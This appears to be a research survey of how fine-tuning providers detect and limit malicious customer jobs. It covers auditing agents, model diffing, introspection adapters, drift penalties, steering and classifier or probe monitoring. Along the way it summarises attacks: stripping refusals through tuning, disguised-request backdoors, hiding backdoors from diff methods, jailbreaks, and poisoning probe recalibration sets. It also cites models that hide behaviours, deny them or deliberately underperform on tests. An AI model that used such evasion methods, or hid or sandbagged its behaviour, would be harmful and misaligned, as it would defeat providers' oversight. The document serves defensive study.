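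In a typical audit, the agent first opens a few training examples and forms a theory about what they teach. It then sends the original and tuned models harmful requests written in the style of the examples. In one audit, it gave each model the customer's instructions and asked for an email designed to steal people's passwords. The original model refused, and the tuned model wrote the email. If the agent finds such a pattern, it can run the adapted test to see how often the tuned model misbehaves. An audit lasts about 20 turns and takes several minutes.

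The auditor compares the tuned model with the original to find harm that the customer's training added, so a request that both models answer doesn't count against the customer.

At the end, the agent writes up its evidence and gives the job a risk score out of 10. Its instructions reserve 9 and 10 for severe and systematic safety failures. The researchers set a threshold and treated any job that reached it as malicious. Lowering the threshold catches more malicious jobs but also flags more innocent ones.

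### What the auditor caught

Egler and colleagues used the same eight malicious jobs and five innocent ones as in the screening tests. Each job fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The innocent jobs used Alpaca, the HelpSteer dataset, protein data, text in Kashmiri, and Betley and colleagues' insecure code for teaching. With 20 audits per job, every row below is based on 160 audits of malicious jobs and 100 of innocent ones. The table leaves out the tool sets covered under data screening.

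| What the auditor could use | Detection with no false positives | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Examples, questions and the standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Examples, questions and the adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Examples, questions, the adapted test and summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
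| All six tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard test on its own is the closest match to what providers run, and at a 1% false positive rate it caught a fifth of the malicious jobs audited. An agent that could only question the model did even worse, because it hadn't seen the training file and didn't know what to ask. When the agent could read the training examples and adapt the test to them, it caught 45.3% without flagging any innocent jobs.

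With all six tools, the agent detected every attack at least once at the threshold of 9. The fine-tuning job built on number sequences from a misaligned teacher model was the hardest to catch. The agent was better at detecting attacks that disguise harmful requests and answers, because it could work out the disguise from the examples, ask its own questions in the same form and read the answers. Egler and colleagues regard this as the most promising result.

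More tools didn't always help. Adding summaries to the adapted test cut detection at 1% false positives from 47.7% to 4.2%, and adding the ability to run programs raised it to 56.2%. The tools' real effects are probably smaller than these changes. The scores are whole numbers and there are few innocent audits, so a single high score for an innocent job can force the threshold up and remove most of the detections. With all six tools, one innocent audit scored 9. Raising the threshold to 10 removes that false alarm but detects only ten of the 160 malicious audits, or 6.2%.

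Combining several audits made the results steadier. In another version, ten agents audited the job separately, and an eleventh read their reports and investigated further before giving the final score. When the agents could only read the training examples and question the models, the group detected 49.4% with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. The group would cost more than ten times as much as a single agent, but only a small part of the price of an average job.

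The choice of model mattered less. With the same two tools and a 1% false positive rate, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of malicious jobs and Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, appropriately gave low scores to innocent jobs but couldn't draw out the harmful behaviour in malicious ones.

Some of the false alarms were reasonable. The model tuned on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were neither coherent nor useful. The model tuned on teaching code would write insecure code when asked. Tuning on Alpaca had already weakened refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Blocking these jobs would be unfair if it meant accusing the customer of malice, but might be sensible if the aim is to keep unsafe models out of use. A provider could ask the auditor to judge the customer's purpose and the model's behaviour separately,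 and give careless customers a chance to fix the problem.

An audit can also wrongly blame a customer, because a skilled enough auditor can trick almost any model into misbehaving, even an untuned one. Egler and colleagues list this as a limitation of their approach.

### How many alarms would be real

As with screening, most alarms would be false if few customers are malicious. If m is the share of jobs that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then the share of flagged jobs that are actually malicious is

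d × m ÷ (d × m + f × (1 − m)).

In the earlier example of 10 malicious jobs among 10,000, an auditor with all six tools and a 1% false positive rate would catch about 5.6 of them and raise the same 100 or so false alarms, so roughly one flag in 19 would be correct. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were malicious, more than a third of the flags would be correct. If only one were malicious, fewer than one in a hundred would be. Nobody outside the providers knows which of these proportions is closest to the real one.

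The 1% is also a rough estimate, because it comes from one false alarm in 100 innocent audits. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. At the low end, about two-thirds of the flags in the example would be correct, and at the high end only one in a hundred would be.

Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the 100 audits as independent when they covered only five jobs. Suppose a tenth of innocent jobs, such as those from toxicology laboratories, always got a high score. A test with five innocent jobs would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of including none of these, in which case the researchers would miss the problem. Auditing the same jobs more often wouldn't help. The test needs hundreds of different innocent jobs, which a provider has in its records.

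Reviewing about 106 flagged jobs is still much easier than reviewing 10,000. At an hour per job, one employee could finish in less than three weeks, and the innocent customers who were flagged would be delayed instead of refused.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that people and auditing agents work well together. A person using an automated auditing agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour, and a malicious customer would have more reason to hide it. Two harmless models are also too few to estimate a false positive rate.

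Human review of flagged jobs does not catch the malicious jobs that the auditor misses. In the example, 4.4 of the ten malicious jobs get through the audit, not counting customers who try again.

### Comparing the tuned model with the original

The provider of a closed model holds the weights of both the original and the tuned version, so it can compare them to look for what training changed without guessing which questions to ask the model. Most research on such comparisons uses open-weight models.

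The simplest comparison uses only the models' predictions. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary text through the original and tuned models and listed the words that the tuned model was more likely to predict. These words show what the training was about even when the text is unrelated. In models with deliberately implanted biases, the method identified more than a third of the biases without any questions aimed at them.

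Other researchers compare the internal activity of the original and tuned models. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an agent that could see these differences identified the broad aim of the training for all but three of the models tested, a success rate of 91%. The grading was generous, since any correct information about the aim counted. The test models had also been trained narrowly. Broad training in the style of general chat left few traces or none, and more realistic training on one subject fell in between. A customer support assistant tuned by an honest customer might therefore look much the same as one with a small harmful addition.

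Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, tries to filter out the harmless changes. The method has four steps:

1. Run 10 to 30 prompts through both models and record their internal activity at one layer.
2. Subtract the original's activity from the tuned model's.
3. Pass the difference through a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool Wang and colleagues used, and discard features that track writing style.
4. Square and add up what remains, and compare the total with that of a model known to have had clean training.

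In the main experiments, the method perfectly separated models trained on some harmful medical advice from clean ones, even when the harmful share of the training data was so small that the models' answers showed nothing wrong. It did not flag harmless changes, such as giving the model a legal persona.

These results come from one author's preprint and from models with 0.5 billion to 2 billion weights, far smaller than a commercial model. When Parekh tried four models, three scored at least 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which is good but below the main model's perfect score. All the harmful data was of one kind. The method also needs a clean model for comparison, ideally tuned on the same subject, and a provider doesn't have one for every customer's job.

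Parekh flags scores more than two standard deviations above the clean average. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, this threshold alone flags about 2.3% of innocent jobs, or 230 in 10,000.

#### Telling a backdoor from ordinary training

Every tuned model differs from its original, because the customer paid to change it. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) therefore compared each backdoored model with a control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal replies. Two results that looked like successful detections were false, because the controls produced them too. For example, one method ranked the trigger near the top of its list, but it did the same for a model in which the trigger did nothing.

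The researchers put five kinds of backdoor into Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, and trained a second version of each to behave like the original on ordinary prompts. Each detection method produced lists of words, and the researchers checked how high a word naming the hidden behaviour appeared. For a model that brought whales into unrelated answers, a good method would put "whale" near the top. The best method, which turns the differences in weights into words, put such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

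This score is useful for comparing methods, but a provider couldn't use it to detect a problem, because the researchers knew which word to look for. A provider wouldn't, so a person or another model would have to read the lists and notice something odd. That is easier when the word is "whale" and the model is a tax assistant than when the behaviour involves words that fit the customer's business.

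The researchers also found a way to hide a backdoor from each of these methods. Training the model to show no sign of the behaviour on ordinary text defeated the comparisons of predictions and internal activity. Changing which weights the training altered, or how the weights were arranged, defeated the comparisons of weights but not the other comparisons. A provider could cover these cases by running both kinds of comparison, but an attacker might combine the tricks.

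A fine-tuning service makes these tricks harder, because the customer can't choose which weights to train, rearrange them or rewrite the training objective. Customers may still be able to use the first trick partly through their training data. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless training examples could hide misbehaviour on the usual questions, so a provider shouldn't assume that every customer's implant leaves a trace on ordinary text.

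### Getting a model to describe its training

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make tuned models report what they had learned. They first tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire safety risks. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to work with all of the copies. A copy with the adapter attached was supposed to describe its own behaviour when asked about unusual habits. The researchers then attached the adapter to models that had not been used to train it.

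This method suits a fine-tuning service because thousands of customers start from the same few base models. Building the adapter takes a lot of effort, but the provider would do it only once for each base model and could then check every tuned version with little effort. In a separate test on Qwen models, accuracy also rose with model size, from 37.7% at 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% at 14 billion. If that trend continues, the method might work better on large commercial models.

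One test reproduced Halawi and colleagues' attack, in which the tuned model behaves normally until the customer uses a disguised form of request. A summarising step reduced the model's reports to five guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. The average success rate was 57.8%, and the method succeeded at least once on seven of the nine models. The reports mentioned that the model no longer refused harmful requests, which a provider could act on, but not how the customer would disguise them.

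In another test, an agent investigated 56 models that had hidden behaviours and had learned to deny them. It identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool. The adapter also gave some warning of models that deliberately perform badly on tests, which matters when a provider relies on test scores. These models reported doing this in 33% of replies, compared with 15.8% for other misbehaving models.

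The 57.8% can't be compared with Egler and colleagues' 56.2%, because the researchers didn't measure how often the same procedure would wrongly flag an innocent customer's model. They do report a high false positive rate in general. When a model has none of the behaviours the adapter was trained on, the adapter tends to produce a false report of one, especially with the untuned Llama model. The adapter could help suggest where an auditor should look, since the auditor can then check the claim against both models, but it would be an unreliable reason to block a customer automatically.

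## Limiting what training can change

Data screening and post-tuning tests are both meant to identify harmful jobs. The provider also runs the training, so it can change how every job works, including jobs that look innocent. With a defence built into training, the provider doesn't have to identify malicious customers. But the defence also applies to honest customers, whose models may learn less as a result.

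### Adding safety examples

The provider can add its own examples to the customer's file, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. The team that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023 tried this through OpenAI's service. Adding enough refusals to its openly harmful file reduced the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. With the harmless Alpaca dataset, the rate fell only from 31.8% to around 20%, and adding more examples didn't lower it further. The team didn't measure how the additions affected the model's performance on the customer's task.

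*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) tests which defences stop emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour beyond the subject of the training data. The researchers fine-tuned open-weight Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on insecure code and on subtly bad legal, medical and security advice.

Adding random harmless conversations reduced the spread but could make the answers less coherent. The researchers did better by scoring each candidate conversation:

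score = (loss of misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) ÷ loss of the aligned model

The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of the reply. A reply scores high if a well-behaved model would probably give it and a misaligned one probably wouldn't, so training on such replies works against the misaligned character. The researchers left out refusals because including refusals had made answers to ordinary questions less coherent. With 5% more data, the method cut misaligned answers from the smaller model by 94.3% on average. A provider worried about refusal removal would have to put some refusals back.

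Harmless examples can still hide misalignment when they are the same general kind as the harmful ones. When Dubiński and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o, the fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original on a test of truthfulness. But when a question shared a theme with the harmful examples, the rate of misaligned answers reached 8.7%.

### Penalising drift from the original model

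A provider can also change what the training program tries to minimise:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ × D(θ, θ₀)

- θ stands for the weights in training, and θ₀ for the original model's weights, which stay fixed.
- L_task is the ordinary loss on the customer's examples.
- D is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token, averaged over the text, which grows as the predictions move apart.
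- λ sets how much the drift counts. At zero the job is ordinary fine-tuning, and at a very high value the model barely changes.

If the original model gives an opening word a probability of 0.1%, the customer's file always uses that word, and all other words are treated as a single alternative, the combined loss is lowest when the tuned model uses the word 97% of the time for λ = 0.1, 18% for λ = 1, and 3% for λ = 10. These percentages are the same whether the word opens an answer about malware or a new report format for an honest customer. The values of λ used in practice aren't comparable with these, because they depend on the model and on how the program averages the penalty.

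In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, the penalty cut the share of misaligned answers after training on bad medical advice from 19.8% to 1.6%. It also stopped the model from learning a harmless kind of arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings. Models trained without the penalty got 30% to 38% of these problems right, while models trained with it got at most 1%. The penalty did no harm when the task was answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, so it is still unclear how much it would hinder a typical customer's training.

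In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) used the penalty to keep fine-tuning from removing refusals. They computed the divergence on the first token of the replies to eight harmful requests that the provider keeps for this purpose, rather than on the customer's file. They also added a third term that trains the model to give complete refusals to those requests.

They trained five open-weight models, with about 3 to 8 billion weights, on wholly harmful data and then sent them harmful coding requests.

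| Training | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| None (original models) | 52.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.1% |
| With the drift penalty only | 71.9% |
| With refusal training only | 43.3% |
| With both | 23.1% |

The original models already answered half the requests, so the full method left them safer than before. A stronger penalty could not replace refusal training. On Llama 3.1 8B, with the penalty alone, raising its weight from 0.6 to 1.5 lowered the share of requests answered from 76.7% to 47.2%, but raising it to 3 increased the share to 92.4%.

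A reply can still turn harmful if only its start is protected. Tian and colleagues also examined 68 requests for which one model, after harmful tuning, still had a 60% to 90% probability of opening with a refusal. In 52 of these cases, the reply began as a refusal but went on to give harmful content.

The protected models passed 48.4% of a standard set of programming tests, compared with 38.2% after ordinary tuning and 42.0% for the originals. That suggests the method doesn't damage general skill, but the training data in these runs was entirely harmful, so the score doesn't show how well an honest customer's model would learn its task. The weights of the safety terms also need careful tuning, and a provider couldn't retune them for every customer. With one model, halving the weight of the refusal term raised the rate of harmful answers from 34.8% to 69.7%, and doubling the weight raised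 it to 59.2%.

### Restricting the direction of change

A provider can train a small adapter instead of the whole model. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, each original weight matrix W₀ stays fixed and training changes only two thin matrices, A and B:

W = W₀ + s × B × A

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter made of two thin matrices, each 16 numbers wide (rank 16), has less than 1% as many numbers as the original. Tian and colleagues used adapters of this rank in all their runs, including the undefended ones, whose models answered 95.1% of harmful requests. Limiting how many numbers training can change therefore doesn't protect refusals.

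The provider can limit the direction of the change instead. If d is a direction of length 1 that matters for refusals, the program can replace each proposed update u with u − (u·d)d, which removes the part of u that lies along d. Safe LoRA, an existing method that Kaczér and colleagues describe, instead projects the finished adapter onto a direction that represents the developer's safety training. Either way, the provider has to know the right directions, and these may change, since *RefusalGuard* found that the patterns behind refusals move during tuning.

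Kaczér and colleagues tested a related method called preventive steering. The provider computes an "evil" vector, the difference between the model's average internal activity when told to be evil and when told to be helpful. It adds a multiple of this vector to the model's activity during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the bad trait, the weights don't have to shift as far toward that trait to fit bad examples.

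Steering cut misaligned answers from the smaller model by 96.6% on average without hurting performance on harmless supervised tasks. Under reinforcement learning, however, it prevented improvement on maths problems. Ordinary training raised the score of a model with 3 billion weights from 66.3% to 90.7%, but the model ended at 66.0% with weak steering and at 38.3% with the strength used in the other tests.

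Inoculation prompting applies the same idea through a prompt. The provider adds an instruction to the training examples telling the model to misbehave, then leaves it out when the model is in use. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained this way on insecure code still behaved well on standard questions, but that several harmless-looking instructions brought the misalignment back.

The table shows Kaczér and colleagues' results for the smaller Qwen model. The first two columns of figures give results after training on bad medical advice, and the last two give results after training on the harmless tasks.

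| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers to medical questions | Hardest altered arithmetic, correct | Faroese questions, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% | 37.7% | 41.6% |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.5% | 52.4% | 38.5% | 40.3% |
| Drift penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0% | 44.6% |
| Preventive steering | 0.2% | 29.7% | 39.2% | 48.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.8% | 52.5% | 38.4% | 43.0% |

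Kaczér and colleagues treat it as an advantage if the model still learns the bad medical advice, since they want to stop the bad behaviour from spreading without blocking the customer's narrow task. They therefore prefer adding selected examples. A provider facing a malicious customer would probably rank the methods differently, because a model that gives bad medical advice half the time is what that customer wanted. The drift penalty and steering made such advice less frequent. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences in the table mean little.

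### Repairing the model after training

The provider can let the job run normally and then try to restore the model's safety. One way is to blend some of the tuned layers with the original ones, for example by replacing W_tuned with (1 − t) × W_tuned + t × W_original, where t is between 0 and 1. A higher t restores more of the original behaviour but also removes more of what the customer trained the model to do.

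Tian and colleagues tested a merging method called SafeMERGE, which still left the models answering 82.8% of harmful requests. They also tested Buffer-and-Reinforce, which absorbs harmful updates during tuning and afterwards adds a separately trained module that strengthens refusals. With this method, the models answered 49.8% of harmful requests, slightly less than the original models did, while the average score on the programming tests fell from 38.2% to 33.4%. Tian and colleagues wrote their own versions of these rival methods, so the original developers might have got better results.

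Another option is more training on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues repaired a GPT-4o model by training it on harmless conversations, and the repaired model also did about as well as the original on the truthfulness test. The test doesn't show whether a repaired model would keep the legitimate skills a customer had trained it to have.

### When the attacker runs the training

Much of the research on defences against fine-tuning concerns open-weight models. A developer tries to make the model tamper-resistant, meaning its safeguards survive further training by someone else, and then publishes the weights. The attacker can study the weights and choose the data, objective, optimiser and training length.

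In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 such defences and sorted them into two strategies. Anchoring is meant to make harmful training ineffective, while self-destruction is meant to make such training ruin the model's general ability. They applied six of the defences to four open models and trained each on harmful data for longer than developers usually test. All 72 runs made the model more harmful. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models scored 0.515 to 0.527 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

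One defence held on one model, Zephyr 7B, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069. The defended model was also less capable from the start, scoring 0.425 on general tests against 0.664 for the undefended version.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) conclude that such safeguards can also fail against methods that don't use fine-tuning, because the harmful knowledge is still in the model.

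These results probably make the defences look weaker than they would be on a fine-tuning service. Papers on defences for services, such as *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) and *Antibody* (2026), assume that the provider controls the training and the customer supplies only the data. Zloczower and colleagues' defences stop acting once the weights are public, whereas a provider can apply a penalty at every update. In Tian and colleagues' tests, longer training made the defended models safer, reducing the share of harmful requests they answered from 36.3% after 300 updates to 23.1% after 600.

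This advantage disappears if the provider hardens the model once and then trains it normally. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) proposes a defence of this kind, which doesn't require the provider to change its fine-tuning service. An earlier defence of this kind, Vaccine, gave almost no protection in Tian and colleagues' tests, where the models still answered 93.9% of harmful requests.

Customers can still choose the number of epochs, though a provider could cap it, and they can fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned. If each job's penalty measures drift from the model at the start of that job, a customer could move the model a long way in small steps, so the provider should always measure drift from its original model. It also has to apply the penalty in later jobs, since Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that misalignment returns after a little training without it.

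Disguised requests are harder to defend against. Tian and colleagues' method rehearses refusals of plainly worded requests, and their tests don't include an attack like Halawi and colleagues', where the customer teaches the model to respond to requests in a disguised form. A drift penalty computed on the customer's own file might resist this better, because the original model would assign the disguised replies a very low probability. It would also make it harder for the model to learn an honest customer's unusual data format. Li and colleagues found that defences applied at only one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks at another, which is a reason to combine limits on training with data screening and post-tuning tests.

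Self-destruction is also a poor fit for a fine-tuning service. An honest customer whose large training file contains a few bad examples could pay for a ruined model, and the provider can refuse to release a harmful model anyway.

### Disclosure and tests on closed models

No provider appears to have said publicly that it uses any of these methods on customers' jobs. OpenAI's and Microsoft's guides describe only data screening and post-tuning tests. The Canadian researchers suspect that OpenAI does more, but they infer this from their models' scores. OpenAI's preference fine-tuning has a setting, beta, that limits drift, but the customer controls it, so it can't serve as a safeguard. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its own reinforcement learning, but this doesn't show that it applies the method to customers' jobs.

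The published tests on closed models cover only defences that work through the training data. Researchers added refusals to the data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmless conversations for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and inoculation prompts for GPT-4.1. An outsider can test these defences by uploading a file, but only the provider can change the training objective. The tests of drift penalties and preventive steering described here used open models with at most 32 billion weights, and none of the tests used a current frontier model.

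A provider could fill much of this gap with its own records. Customers often upload a test file with their training data, so where its data policy allows, the provider could rerun a sample of past jobs with and without a drift penalty and compare the scores. This would show how much the penalty lowers performance on honest customers' real tasks, for which the arithmetic and Faroese tests give only indirect evidence.

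## Filters and monitoring once the tuned model is in use

A tuned model that has passed every earlier check still runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can inspect each request and reply, usually with a classifier, as in data screening. Even if a customer's training removes the model's refusals, it can't change the classifier, which is a separate model with its own weights.

An invented example shows how much rests on the classifier after refusal removal. A harmful answer reaches the customer only if the model complies and the classifier misses the answer:

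P(harmful answer delivered) = P(model complies) × P(classifier misses it)

Suppose the original model complies with 1% of harmful requests and the classifier misses 5% of harmful answers. Then one harmful request in 2,000 gets a harmful answer past the classifier. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 100% and the classifier still misses 5%, one in 20 does. A customer who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent, but would almost certainly set off the classifier at least once. Blocked attempts are therefore evidence that a customer may be malicious, but they only help if the provider counts them and acts on them.

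### How OpenAI responds to risky requests

OpenAI added automatic checks for dangerous information when it introduced GPT-5. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes several measures, which range from a short delay to loss of access:

- OpenAI sorts each request by risk.
- It may hold back a reply while it runs further checks. If the reply fails them, the user sees no text at all.
- If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning.
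- If OpenAI is highly confident that one end user has broken its policies, it can block that user and leave the rest of the organisation alone. It currently can't reverse such a block.
- If the risky requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to GPT-5.

Blocking one end user depends on safety identifiers, codes that a customer's product attaches to requests to show which user sent them. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends them but does not require them. They help an honest company whose chatbot attracts a dangerous user. A malicious customer assigns the codes and could make up a new one, so only action against the whole organisation would stop that customer. The seven-day deadline also suits honest companies, which need time to find the culprit, better than it suits malicious customers.

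OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a separate system for models that the company rates High or Critical for hacking ability. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend access while it reviews the activity. The suspension can cover the entire organisation if it doesn't use safety identifiers. OpenAI is still calibrating the system and expects it to flag some legitimate security work. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a notice about extra checks, which can delay a reply, doesn't by itself mean the company has found a violation.

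### Whether the filters cover tuned models

OpenAI doesn't say whether these checks apply to tuned models. It describes the risk classification as a measure for GPT-5 and later models, but its customers can tune only older ones. The cybersecurity checks depend on a model's rating, and OpenAI's two examples are GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. Even for GPT-5.6, OpenAI limited the additional checks to certain models at first.

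OpenAI says it runs safety checks on "all fine-tuned models", but the link it provides leads to the test it gives each tuned model once, before release.

The gap may be deliberate. OpenAI built the newer checks for more capable models, and a filter for expert-level biology adds less protection to a model that knows less biology. The gap would be serious if a provider let customers tune a model that it already considers dangerous without safeguards. Customers can filter their own products with the Moderation API, but a malicious customer would have no reason to.

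Microsoft says its Azure cloud checks requests and replies in real time, whether the model is "base or fine-tuned". Classifiers separate from the model do the checking. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists four main harm categories, each with four severity levels from safe to high. If a request reaches the severity limit, the customer gets an error, and if a reply does, the service withholds it or cuts it off partway.

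| Safeguard | What it looks for | Tuned models | What some customers can loosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's risk classification | Dangerous information, with a focus on biology and chemistry | Not stated | Approved life scientists can get a less restricted service |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity checks | Suspicious hacking activity | Not stated; depends on the model's rating | Approved security professionals can get more capable cyber models |
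| Azure's content filter | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | Covered | Any customer can adjust severity limits; approved customers can switch the filter off |
| Azure's abuse monitoring | Repeated or severe misuse | Covered | Approved customers can opt out of stored samples and human review |

A customer who tunes o4-mini therefore faces a documented filter on Azure but not at OpenAI. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the service attaches an error message to the reply. An honest developer can watch for that message and discard the reply, but a malicious customer would keep it.

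### How well classifiers work

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed results for classifiers that protect a commercial model. It trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions. Paid testers tried to find a single method to make the guarded model answer eight dangerous questions. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

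| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, which judges replies without the request | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
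| Final system, which also reads the model's internal activity | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The first Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic described in 2025, refused 0.38% of real traffic. On a service with a million requests a day, that would be 3,800 refusals, compared with 500 for the final system. Most of these refusals would presumably affect honest users, so the lower rate makes it easier for a provider to keep such a filter on for everyone.

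The improvement in security is less certain than the reduction in cost. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000, which includes the earlier design's rate of 1.9. In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, no tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final system. But expert testers outside the paid programme found such methods for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

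Safeguards vary widely between companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four deployed systems in July 2026 for help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on most requests in a subject. An automated search found 63 for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an estimated $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $278 each. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither did experts who guided the search by hand.

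None of these testers could fine-tune the model they attacked. The whole-system results also reflect the model's own refusals, which a malicious customer may already have removed, so they probably overstate how well the same filters would work on a tuned model. Attackers who rely on prompts also tend to get worse answers when they evade a filter. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, two evasion methods cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and 49% with the other. A customer who can train the model may avoid much of that loss. *Trojan-Speak* concludes that classifiers that read text are not enough once an attacker has fine-tuning access, and that monitors of the model's internal activity make such attacks considerably harder.

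Filters also interfere with legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company tried to use Claude to investigate. Claude's guardrails misclassified Hugging Face's reverse engineering as an attack, and the company switched to open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

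### Monitors that read the model's internal activity

The final Anthropic system begins with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed that activity, and it can pick up signs of harm that aren't visible in the text. But it was trained on activity from one particular set of weights, and a customer's fine-tuning changes those weights.

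Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how much updates degraded probes in two small open-weight models. The study trained probes on the original models and tested them again, unchanged, after each model was updated. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, and counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop.

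Probe performance dropped sharply in 43% to 54% of the tests on fine-tuned models, but in only 1% to 3% of those on models that had been compressed to run more cheaply. Probes for personal information declined most, and those that separate safe from unsafe requests declined least. Duan repaired all 111 damaged cases chosen for a repair test by mapping the new model's activity back onto the old model's, without labeling new examples. Providers can move text filters between models more easily because these filters don't depend on a model's internals.

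A probe can also fail in use while still ranking examples correctly, because the provider has to choose a threshold score above which it blocks requests. Suppose harmless requests have normally distributed scores and the provider sets the threshold to flag 1% of them. If fine-tuning raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the ranking doesn't change, but the probe now flags about 15% of harmless requests. If fine-tuning lowers every score, more harmful requests fall below the threshold.

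*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports 18 comparisons of frozen guardrail probes before and after public model updates. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of them, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case, and at least halved in one. AUC barely changed in any of the 18, so a provider that checked only AUC would have missed these shifts.

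Resetting the threshold on a stored set of harmless requests brought the rate back to its target. But when Shire and Kim slipped a small number of harmful requests into that set, the reset probe flagged less than 2% of harmful requests, so a provider should write its own reference requests and not take them from the customer's traffic. In a few runs, an attacker who controlled the whole update also reduced detection of one kind of harm without disturbing the checks that used no labels. Testing the probe on known harmful requests exposed the change. This attack would be harder through a fine-tuning service, where a customer controls only the training data and a few settings, but the provider could run the same test on every tuned model at little cost.

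Skipping that test would be risky for a system like Anthropic's, in which a probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. If a customer's training made the probe less sensitive, the stronger classifier would not receive the traffic that the probe missed.

### What filters miss and who can switch them off

Filters cover only a few kinds of harm. Azure's filter leaves out the same harms as its check on training files, such as fraud and malware, and OpenAI's newer checks concentrate on biology, chemistry and hacking. An implanted behaviour may also not look harmful. A classifier that reads a coding assistant's reply would have to find a security hole in the code, and it can't tell from one reply whether the hole is a mistake or something the customer trained the model to insert.

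Any Azure customer can set the content filter to block only high-severity content. Only customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can get approval to turn it off partly or completely. Customers can separately get approval to opt out of the stored samples and human review used in abuse monitoring, often because they handle confidential data. Automatic review may continue, but Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. If automatic review finds signs of serious abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask them to accept human review again.

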